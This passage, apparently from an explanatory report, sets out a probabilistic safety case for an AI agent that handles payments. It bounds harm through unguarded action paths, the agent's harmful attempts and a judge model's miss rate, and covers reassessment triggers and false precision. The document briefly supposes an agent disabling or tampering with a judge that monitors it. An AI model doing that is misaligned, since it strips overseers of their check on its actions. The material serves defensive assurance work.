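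| Simple | Supporting: fewer tools mean fewer paths to check | A named person has read the code and traced the paths | Nobody has done the analysis, which makes simplicity idle |
| Auditable | Supporting: records supply *u*, *h* and *m* | The log agrees with bank and network records | A claim that the company detects wrong payments within a day, which makes it carrying |
| Independent of the model | Supporting: separate control makes tampering harder | The agent has no access to the judge's weights, prompt or settings | Evidence that the agent can disable any judge it shares control with |

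None of the six is a carrying property. The claim no longer follows if an unguarded path is in regular use, if the agent can switch off both safeguards, or if both miss more than half of the harmful attempts.

### When to reassess

The bound also shows which evidence a change invalidates.

- A new tool may open an unguarded path, so the company has to check coverage again and collect new trials for *u*.
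- A new credential, such as the password to the company's bank account, can do the same without any new tool.
- A new version of the agent's model changes what the agent attempts, and therefore *h*. It also calls for a new test of the sandbox. A new version of the judge changes *m*.
- A new rule set changes *m*, so the gate and the judge need another joint run on fresh harmful cases.
- A new adversary changes both *h* and *m*. This could happen when the company publishes the agent's email address.

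Evidence about the other terms can stay. For example, new payment rules don't invalidate the 3,000 trials if the code that routes actions through the gate hasn't changed.

A harmful event during the trials also requires a reassessment. Suppose data leaks at action 100 and the company closes the path. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. With one failure, the 95 percent bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need roughly 4,640 more clean actions, compared with 3,000 after a restart. The caution is reasonable because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be.

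### The objection of false precision

One input to the total of 1.013 in 1,000 comes from a different system and another is only an upper bound, so the total is less precise than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider probabilities for design faults infeasible and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability because the available ones did not produce trustworthy results.

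Even a deliberately cautious estimate can mislead when used in a further calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 earlier babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent, about a third of the 5.3 percent obtained with the paper's best estimate of that rate.

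The manager's calculation has a similar weakness. The trials are compatible with *u* being zero, and if it is, filter misses would cause all the remaining harm. A perfect filter lowers the bound the company can claim by 1 percent, but it might prevent a much larger share of the actual harm. If the manager is 90 percent confident that no path is unguarded, the expected value of *u* after 3,000 clean trials is at most about 0.04/*n*, or 1.3 in 100,000. That equals *h* × *m*, so the judge would deserve as much attention as coverage.

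The numbers can still serve their purpose, which is to rank the premises, because a ranking can survive large errors. On the trials alone, coverage ranks first whatever the value of *m*, because even a filter that missed everything would contribute no more than the bound on *u*. An error in *h* could reverse the order, so the manager should check *h* before paying for a more exact estimate of *m*. Even invented figures can help decide what to measure. *Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (2026) uses openly illustrative numbers for a caregiving robot with three safety layers. Its safety figure is 77 percent when calculated from the layers' separate success rates and 83 percent after adding assumed rates of joint failure. Neither figure describes a real robot, but the difference shows that joint failures are worth measuring.

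Littlewood and Strigini add that people who reject the numbers still disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about probabilities. Rushby notes that aviation guidance describes its numerical targets as "aids to engineering judgment". In that spirit, the manager should report the result as "about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from paths we have not ruled out", and leave out the third decimal place.
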